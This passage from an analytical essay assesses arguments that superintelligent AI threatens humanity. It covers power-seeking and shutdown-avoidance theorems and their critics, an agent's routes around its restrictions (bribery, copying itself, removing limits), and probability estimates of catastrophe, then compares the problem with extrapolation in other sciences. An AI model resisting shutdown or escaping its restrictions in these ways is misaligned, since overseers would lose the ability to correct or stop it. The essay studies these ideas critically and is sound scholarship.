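As a small example of the argument, suppose an agent must choose between four final outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and will stay forever in whichever it enters. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say between 0 and 1. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and is not assumed to fear death or want to dominate. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for only a quarter of reward functions, and an optimal agent will avoid it for the other three quarters. With a thousand final outcomes, shutdown would be best for one reward function in a thousand.

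Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the present state, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of *n* draws is on average *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that can still reach all four outcomes therefore has a power of 4/5. Once it has shut down, its power is 1/2, because only one draw remains available to it.

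The theorem applies to any reward function and doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. It concerns every way of reassigning the function's numbers to the states. If shutdown is one of four outcomes, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, of which 6 put the 3 on shutdown and 18 put it somewhere else. Turner and colleagues compare the arrangements to voters. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one set of outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

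The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. Moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available, so moving left is a mistake for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues' proof covers optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all observable by the agent. They acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. The result about shutdown also assumes that shutdown is a single permanent state and that the agent maximizes average reward. In the proof, "most" counts every arrangement of rewards once, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense,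 but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else.

Keeping options open isn't always the best choice, even inside the model. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a case where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that gains less power is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because for most of them the more powerful state is a detour.

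Turner later rejected this use of his work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post in which he had presented the idea, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of reward. In the theorem, the agent pursues reward, whereas in real training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, and the finished network may pursue something else. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had by then dropped the unrealistic assumption that agents are optimal. They studied "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that a change in some setting can redirect from one outcome to another, and found that many kinds qualify, from optimal agents to ones that learn from experience. Their result does not establish which setting a real system will have.

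### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that the argument needs more than the claim that power is useful for most goals. It also needs the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue power, and the claim that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require showing that an AI's other concerns would not hold it back in the same way.

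He makes three objections to the theorem. First, it concerns the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity, but it gives little reason to think that an AI would want to do so. An agent that keeps its options open might be doing so to save the whales.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the small case above, suppose Dreamland has 97 final outcomes and the world outside has three. By the same counting, Dreamland is best for 97% of reward functions. If that method is reliable, we can make most AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard the Dreamland outcomes as much the same, then the number of states is little help in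 predicting what the agent will choose, and we can no longer use the fact that shutdown is only one state to infer that the agent will avoid it. I think this is the most damaging of the three objections, because it shows that the answer depends on how someone chose to divide up the possibilities.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent is like. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him favour robbing her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values by shuffling them.

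This works against the theorem, but it doesn't show that an AI's training will resemble a good upbringing. To make that plausible, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, a well-known thought experiment. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can recognize the intended limits of an instruction, which older and simpler systems could not. But a fraudster could give the same answer, and it doesn't show what the model would do if it had the power to act.

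Gallow tests instrumental convergence with decision theory. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence called Sia are a random sample from all possible desires. The strength of her desire for each possible world is random and independent of the others, with the same average for every world and symmetric chances of falling above or below it. He then proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Acquiring resources would not serve all the desires she might have. For example, if she wanted to fetch a pint of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to acquire the world's resources would only delay her.

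This does not contradict the power-seeking theorem, because the two results are about different comparisons. In the four-outcome case, a randomly chosen reward function is as likely to rank shutdown above any one alternative as below it, but shutdown is best only a quarter of the time because it has three alternatives. The models also differ in what an agent can care about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, whereas Sia can also have desires about which act she performs, so she may dislike interrupting her calculation of pi even to gain more computers.

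Gallow does find some convergence. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction. Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* defends the view that changing its goal does not in itself make an agent irrational.

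One of Gallow's results is less comforting than his conclusion. In a decision with *n* available acts, there is at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance that Sia will choose any given one. If she has four options and one is to dispose of humanity, the chance that she chooses it is at least 12.5%. That is far from "probably", but a power station with that chance of disaster would be unacceptable. The result also assumes that her desires are random, which nobody believes of a trained system, so it should not reassure or frighten us very much.

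In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help us predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The theorems have made the idea of instrumental convergence clearer and narrower, but they do not prove the premise that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours.

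### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell instead assumed that the AI pursues the goal it was given, and asked what happens if that goal includes only some of the things people care about.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, people need food, warmth and clean air, and 12 units of resources can be divided among these three needs in any way. People's wellbeing is measured by multiplying the three amounts, so having none of any one is fatal. An even split gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now suppose a machine is built to maximize only food times warmth. At first it may improve people's lives by cutting waste. But any unit used for air could go to food or warmth instead, so the machine ends up giving 6 units to each of those and none to air, and everyone suffocates. The machine doesn't have to be hostile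 to people or have unusual goals for this to happen.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in a more general model that, under stated conditions, optimizing an incomplete goal without limit drives people's welfare below any given level. The result depends heavily on these conditions, which require that the things people value compete for shared resources and that the machine can push the trade-off to the extreme. The paper also shows that the outcome can be much better if people can correct the goal along the way. In my example, somebody could notice the stale air and add it to the list. The theorem explains why an uncorrectable optimizer would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be uncorrectable.

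### Undecidability

Some results in computer science appear to show that nobody could ever prove an AI safe. The first was Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no checker can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

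Henry Rice extended this in the 1950s to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the idea to superintelligence. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary calculation and harms people once the calculation ends, if it ever does. Deciding whether the program is harmful means deciding whether the calculation ends, which no method can do in every case. They concluded that no general procedure could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

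Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for every program. It's still possible to prove things about a particular program, and one that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check. Computer scientists have proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has nearly nine thousand lines of code, does what its specification requires. They could do this because they wrote the kernel with a proof in mind. A cautious regulator could likewise approve only programs that come with a proof, without solving Turing's halting problem.

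Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network won't harm people, because it has billions of parameters that no one designed and because nobody has a formal definition of "harms people" to check it against. These obstacles are serious but practical, and research may or may not overcome them. Undecidability limits proofs of danger as much as proofs of safety, so it doesn't support the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. It also applies to ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

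### Why a good model may be impossible to solve

The theorems so far describe worlds much simpler than ours. Cowen has demanded a model, and in *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) tried to work out what a better one would need. They examined what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The name comes from an economist's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. Even if it is, it implies extinction only in the limit of extreme optimization, which may be unattainable.

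They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will reach the Moon. Bob replies that the rocket is pointing directly at the Moon, that the Moon will move away, and that the rocket is too slow to get there first. The two agree to settle the matter with a model. A perfectly realistic one might need mathematics that nobody has invented yet, so they look for a cruder one that can still test Bob's argument. It must at least represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and give the rocket's travel time. A drawing with a stationary Moon fails this test. A better drawing may meet all the requirements and still be useless because it omits the Moon's diameter, so the requirements are necessary but not guaranteed to be sufficient.

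Kovarik and colleagues then treat the argument for extinction in the same way. Each of its four steps sets a condition that a model must meet to test the argument.

| Step in the argument | What a model must therefore contain |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. | "Human" and "harm" can't be basic elements. A model in which the agent has two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" is useless. |
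| A flawed goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource. | The agent must be able to take apart or alter virtually anything. |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. | Some outcomes must represent human extinction. |
| Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. | At least one way round the restrictions must exist. |

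For the last step, they consider four ways the agent might get around its restrictions. It might act through other people or institutions, build copies or helpers, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen. Their example is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could bribe a bystander, send its software to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

Whatever the argument, someone must also have designed the model as a reasonable attempt to represent reality, which rules out chess as a model of medieval war. And a team of outstanding experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and show rigorously that they are near-optimal, because otherwise no one can prove anything with the model.

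The last requirement conflicts with the others. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker are solvable in this sense, while the real world meets all the other conditions but can't be solved. Each condition taken from the argument makes a model harder to analyse. A world that an agent can take apart has vastly more possible states than one with fixed pieces, and other people who respond flexibly to the agent add still more. Removing people, values and loose parts until the mathematics becomes manageable also removes what the argument was about. We could solve the small case with four outcomes in a few lines because it contains no human beings and "shutdown" is just a label.

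That explains much of the gap between the theorems and the threat claim. But Kovarik and colleagues haven't proved that every adequate model is intractable. They say it seems possible, which is an inductive judgement. They also suggest splitting the problem into parts and studying each with a manageable model, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did with incomplete goals. A model that nobody can solve exactly may still be useful for experiments, such as the outbreaks epidemiologists simulate. But a realistic experiment on the threat claim might need an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI, whether or not the danger is real, might be invisible to present scientific methods.

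### Carlsmith's six premises

We can still assign probabilities to premises we can't prove. Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises must be at least 40% sure that all six are true, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the six 10% doubts. The figure is exactly 40% if no two premises can fail together, 90% if they can only fail all together, and 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) if they are independent.

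The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates therefore gives the probability that all six are true, even if the premises depend on one another.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the lines above | Probability so far |
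|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
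| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. The first two lines concern whether anyone could and would want to build the technology, so we should leave them out when comparing his figures with the threat claim. The remaining four multiply to about 10%. This doesn't refute the threat claim, because his systems need not be superintelligent and his forecast stops in 2070. But 10% is far below "probably", so one of the most careful arguments for worrying about AI is not an argument for the threat claim as Yudkowsky and Soares would state it.

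Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation because he thinks it commits what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, though that alone proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The more likely error is that Silver kept the odds about even throughout, when a candidate who had survived the first three stages would have shown himself to be much stronger than expected and should have had better than even odds in the fourth. People find it hard to truly imagine that something they doubt has already happened. In Carlsmith's chain, someone who did imagine misaligned AIs already seizing power on a large scale might well give the next step a probability above 40%.

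Adding premises also tends to lower the product of their probabilities, because few people assign 100% to any premise. And catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, aligned systems might be easy to build, but a careless company could deploy a misaligned one anyway. The product omits such cases, so it is at best a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### Survival stories

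In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive the next few thousand years, and they describe four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. If alignment works, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. If oversight works, some systems have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

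Each story has its own difficulty. Progress and investment so far count against a technical plateau, and even AIs of human ability might be dangerous if millions of them were in charge of weapons and industry. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although every country would gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident might finally persuade people to agree to one. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the AIs' possible resentment of human control. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful.

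The probability of disaster is the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four. If each chance were even, the result would be about 6%. For the result to be below 1% with equal chances, each story would need at least a 68% chance of succeeding even after all the earlier ones had failed. Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that confident optimists have more to justify than they realize.

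The method also shows how much a defender of the threat claim has to justify. If somebody has built a superintelligence, both plateaus have already failed, and only alignment and oversight remain. For disaster to be more likely than not, the chance that alignment fails multiplied by the chance that oversight then fails must exceed one half. Chances of 80% and 70% would be enough, since their product is 56%. With 60% for each, the product is 36% and the threat claim would be false, so a person can be pessimistic about each safeguard and still reject the claim.

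The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. He imagines many superintelligences, most misaligned and none supervised by humans, that prevent one another from taking over. People survive because no single AI is strong enough to destroy them, much as no single person has ever been able to destroy humanity. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Dung says the method gives an upper bound on the risk because it omits any survival stories its users overlook, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they overlook some routes to disaster. He recommends using both.

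In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's scenario to the list, but they doubt that it makes much difference. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter, the real reason will probably be on your list. The analogy is weaker than they suppose, because we know why people miss parties from having seen many people miss them, but nobody has yet seen whether a civilization survives superintelligence.

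They also point out that having many AIs may not be safe. If one in five were aligned and they all bargained peacefully, humanity might end up with a fifth of the world's resources, which is better than a one-in-five chance of surviving. But the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might destroy humanity before the others could intervene.

Dung's bounds are useful only if their input probabilities are right. A list of survival stories gives no valid upper bound if its author is too optimistic about oversight, and Carlsmith's product gives no valid lower bound if misaligned systems are less likely to seek power than he thought. Dung notes that a lower bound above the upper one would reveal a mistake. But the bounds can be consistent and still be wrong, because one person's hopes or fears can distort both calculations in the same direction.

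## How scientists support predictions they cannot test directly

No one has observed a civilization encountering a superintelligence, so the probabilities in calculations like Carlsmith's have to come from evidence about other things. Similarly, astronomers make predictions about ten-kilometre asteroids striking the Earth, and physicists make predictions about Hawking radiation from black holes, though no one has observed either. How much confidence such a prediction deserves depends on what connects the observed cases to the unobserved one.

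### Bismuth and wax

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2003) compares two inferences that have the same form. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists will publish an element's melting point after measuring a few samples, but the inference about wax is much weaker. Chemistry explains the difference, since elements are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which may melt at different temperatures.

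Norton calls a fact that licenses an induction its material postulate. He argues that every good induction depends on one, and that no general rule for getting from "some" to "all" is reliable. People have tried to rescue such rules by adding that nature is uniform. But nature is uniform only in certain respects, and as soon as you list them you are stating particular facts about particular things. Russell's advice was to look for the law behind a regularity. Norton asks for less, since a modest fact about one kind of substance can be enough, even if it has exceptions. (Sulphur is an element, but it has several forms with different melting points.)

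This has the practical advantage, as Norton describes it, of moving the risk from the form of the inference to a fact that people can investigate. We can test whether a substance is an element, but no measurement can settle whether it is safe to infer "all" from "some". When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers used the law of gravitation to work out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune. They didn't have to decide whether unseen causes make good explanations in general.

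The licensing fact needs evidence too, and inferring it from that evidence requires another licensing fact. Norton accepts this but denies that the regress is infinite or demonstrably harmful. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the main controversies about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims. This is partly right, since two chemists can agree on every fact about bismuth and still disagree about how many samples to melt before publishing. In the dispute over superintelligence, though, the facts themselves are missing. Under Norton's theory, both sides would need to name the fact about AI systems that licenses an inference from today's models to a superintelligence, and then look for evidence of it.

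### The extrapolator's circle

Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, studied how biologists and social scientists apply a result from one population to another. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) describes a difficulty he calls the extrapolator's circle, which Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. For example, toxicologists test a suspect chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. To apply the result to people, they have to know that rats resemble people in whatever determines the effect. But if they already knew in detail how the chemical acts in people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

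Anyone who infers how a superintelligence will behave from how a present model behaves faces the same circularity, whether the behavior is good or bad. The inference is reliable only if the two systems are alike in the relevant respects, and we can't check that because we can't examine the superintelligence.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers identify the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare only some of those steps in people, preferably late ones that must occur for the effect to happen. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but experimenters had not found that it does so in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

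Biochemists found that rats, mice and humans all begin to metabolize aflatoxin in much the same way. Mice then detoxify the product very efficiently, while rats and humans don't. In rats the product attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells outside the body. They concluded, without testing aflatoxin on people, that the rat was a better guide than the mouse to its effects in humans.

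Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the aflatoxin case was easier than many others because people had already eaten the toxin and fallen ill. He calls this attributive extrapolation, in which researchers look for the cause of an existing effect. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the place they are studying. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. People elsewhere might use the nets for fishing, and until someone hands out nets there, no data exist on what they would do. Researchers can still test parts of the causal chain, for instance by checking whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes. They can also ask people what they would do with a net, though the answers may be unreliable.

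Researchers cannot directly test forecasts about superintelligence, but they can test some of the claims those forecasts depend on, such as whether training produces unintended goals. They can also ask a model what it would do with more power, though its answer may be unreliable.

Steel adds that an intervention can change how a system works. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, which at first made rich and poor better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented combine harvesters, and labourers earned less. Even someone who perfectly understood how the village economy worked before the project could have wrongly predicted how it would work afterwards.

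*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best so far but suggests that some extrapolations may work without process tracing. Physics is a good place to look for examples, because physicists can sometimes calculate how an effect changes with size without tracing every step that produces it.

### Small asteroids and large ones

Asteroid impacts, which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with AI, are a risk that scientists can estimate from smaller events of the same kind. Rocks about a metre across hit the atmosphere dozens of times a year and mostly burn up as fireballs. Peter Brown and colleagues analysed eight and a half years of flashes that US military satellites had detected, and in 2002 they fitted a formula to them:

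N = 37 × D^(−2.7)

Here N is the average number of objects at least D metres across that hit the Earth each year. The formula gives 37 a year at one metre and about one every thousand years at 50 metres, roughly the size of the object that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908. At one kilometre it gives one every 3.4 million years. The satellites had detected nothing bigger than about nine metres, so the one-kilometre figure is an extrapolation to objects more than a hundred times larger than any in the data.

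The theory that supports the prediction describes how asteroids collide and shatter, and how their fragments shatter in turn. In 1969 the physicist J. S. Dohnanyi calculated that if large and small rocks were equally hard to break, their numbers would eventually follow a formula of this kind with an exponent of 2.5. Over a thousandfold range of size, the difference between 2.5 and 2.7 changes the answer by a factor of four. Gravity also helps hold large asteroids together, so they aren't as easy to break as the calculation assumes, and we should expect a single exponent to be only a rough guide.

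Telescopes provide an independent check. Astronomers have found nearly all of the near-Earth asteroids bigger than a kilometre, which number a little under a thousand. Based on their orbits, each has on average about a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in any given year. Together they should therefore produce about one impact every 500,000 years, so the formula for small impacts underestimates the rate of large ones by a factor of about seven. Geologists can also check the rate by counting craters on the Moon, which they date using rocks from the Apollo missions.

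An error of a factor of seven is tolerable for only some purposes. Astronomers know about this error because they have a second method that doesn't rely on small impacts.

### Models in wind tunnels and towing tanks

An engineer who wants to know the drag on a new car can put a small model of it in a wind tunnel. Having the same shape isn't enough, because air flows differently round small objects. What licenses the inference is a result about the equations of fluid motion. If you measure every length as a multiple of the car's length and every speed as a multiple of the car's speed, then at speeds well below that of sound only one number remains in the equations. It takes its name from the engineer Osborne Reynolds:

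Re = ρvL / μ

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, v the speed, L the length of the object and μ the fluid's viscosity, or how thick it is. In 1883 Reynolds ran a thread of dye through water in glass pipes and found that smooth flow broke up into eddies at about the same Reynolds number in pipes of different widths. Two flows round the same shape with the same Reynolds number have the same pattern, even if one fluid is air and the other is water.

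To match the real car's Reynolds number in ordinary air, a one-tenth scale model has to move ten times as fast as the car. If the car travels at 30 metres per second, the model has to move at 300, which is so close to the speed of sound that the air compresses and the calculation no longer applies. The engineer could test the model in water instead, where 20 metres per second would be enough because water is about fifteen times less viscous than air relative to its density.

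Ships are harder to model because they make waves. To reproduce the waves, a model must have the same ratio of speed to the square root of length as the ship. A model at one twenty-fifth scale would have to move at a fifth of the ship's speed to reproduce the waves, but at twenty-five times the ship's speed to reproduce the friction. In the 1870s the engineer William Froude matched the waves, measured friction separately by towing planks, and used both results to calculate the full-size ship's resistance. His predictions agreed well with measurements of a real warship, HMS *Greyhound*, taken while another ship towed it.

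Froude knew which property of the ship his model failed to reproduce, so he could correct for it. This is much better than just hoping the model is similar enough. Engineers can also usually build the full-size object eventually and measure it, which lets them find errors in their method.

### From a tube of gas to the climate

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall sent radiant heat through a tube of gas and found that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb it, while oxygen and nitrogen hardly do. To get from the tube to the planet, climate scientists calculate how heat passes up through the atmosphere, where each layer absorbs some of it and emits some according to its own temperature. For carbon dioxide, the results come close to a simple rule:

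extra heating = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀) watts per square metre

C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the planet would have to warm by about 1.2°C to radiate that much more heat into space.

This answer assumes that nothing else changes, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and ice melts and clouds change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment includes these effects and gives a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Tyndall's measurements strongly support the first part of the calculation. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from clouds, and measuring gas in a tube reveals very little about them.

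The theory also predicts that extra carbon dioxide should warm the ground and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this cooling in 1967, and instruments later detected it, though ozone loss also contributed.

Old climate projections provide a more direct check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with what happened. A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its emissions estimates are wrong, so Hausfather's team also compared how much warming each projection gave for a given amount of extra heating with what was observed. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, for example, projected warming about 50% too fast, mainly because he expected larger increases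 in some greenhouse gases than occurred.

Forecasts about AI also need to separate when a superintelligence will arrive from what it would do if it arrived. But climate scientists could check their predictions of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide would cause, because carbon dioxide kept rising and the temperature responded by a fraction of a degree at a time. Even they have much less evidence about how the climate would behave after warming by five degrees.

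### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened at CERN, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. The collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the planet, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Running the collider to see what happened was not an acceptable test of these fears, and the same is true of building a superintelligence to see whether it is dangerous.

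Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that collisions as energetic as those in the LHC already happened in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and one with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces such a collision when it strikes a particle at rest. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these rays land on each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the area and age of the Earth gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions so far. About 10¹⁷ were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

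Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the comparison. A heavy object made by a cosmic ray would keep moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC's head-on collisions might be almost at rest. If the object had an electric charge, the Earth would have stopped it anyway. For black holes without a charge, they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see many old ones.

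This avoids the extrapolator's circle because physicists don't need to know exactly what a stable microscopic black hole would do to the Earth if they can observe places where it would do more damage.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praise the physicists for arranging their arguments in layers. According to accepted theory, microscopic black holes evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, the black holes should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth. Cosmic rays would already have left many there, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the survival of the dense stars shows that they aren't dangerous.

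Ord and colleagues also describe a flawed safety argument. Physicists had defended the safety of an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, partly by citing the survival of the Earth and other bodies under cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Even if most planets were destroyed, all the observers would be on the surviving ones. Allowing for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had been running for five years by then. Dense stars elsewhere are better evidence in this respect, because we would still be here to notice if black holes destroyed them.

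A safety argument of this sort covers only a certain range of energies. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as energetic as the LHC, Sokolov and Pshirkov redid the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) rather than assume the old conclusion still applied.

### Black holes in the laboratory

The claim that microscopic black holes evaporate rests on Hawking radiation, a glow that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Nobody has seen it from a real black hole, because it is far too weak to detect against the background radiation of the universe. In 1981 the physicist William Unruh suggested looking for the same effect in a moving fluid.

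If water drained from a bath faster than sound could travel up through it, no sound could escape, just as no light can escape from a black hole. Physicists call this a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. In suitable conditions, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those Hawking used for black holes, so the fluid should produce a faint thermal hum. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported this effect in a cloud of ultracold atoms, where he could measure both sides of the horizon, the boundary past which sound cannot escape, and look for matching pairs of sound particles.

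Shahbazi (2023), in *Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role*, argues that such experiments can tell us about real black holes because the fluid and the black hole share a structure. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, disagree. An experiment on a fluid can show that anything these equations describe will radiate. But it is disputed whether the equations describe real black holes, because Hawking's derivation involves wavelengths so short that physicists expect known theories to break down. Crowther and colleagues conclude that the experimenters assume what they hope to confirm.

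Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, had already used Bayes' rule to argue that such experiments can provide evidence about real black holes. They start from the hypothesis that the radiation doesn't depend on the fine structure of whatever produces it, whether a liquid, a gas of cold atoms or spacetime. Observing the radiation in each new kind of fluid makes this hypothesis more probable, which in turn raises the probability that black holes radiate.

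Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and black holes are 90% likely to radiate if it is true and 50% likely if it is false. With these invented numbers, the overall probability that they radiate is 70%. If experiments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 90%, the overall figure rises to 86%, but testing more fluids can never raise it above 90%. Dardashti and colleagues found that the probability also levels off in their general model, and they don't claim that analogue experiments could settle the matter.

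The calculation is correct, but it depends on the 90% and the 50% being different, and Crowther and colleagues object that this assumes the link in dispute. A sceptic who thinks fluids have no bearing on spacetime will make the two figures equal, and then the experiments won't change the sceptic's view. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) notes that even the defenders require independent evidence that the radiation doesn't depend on such details. Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiments can't establish their own relevance. But they go too far in saying that the experiments can't confirm anything about black holes, because the results should count as evidence for people who have some independent reason to accept the link. Experiments that induce a small AI model to deceive its trainers raise the same problem, because their relevance to a superintelligence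 depends on what else we know about the two systems.

### Castle Bravo and TGN1412

On 1 March 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, as Ord and colleagues recount. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

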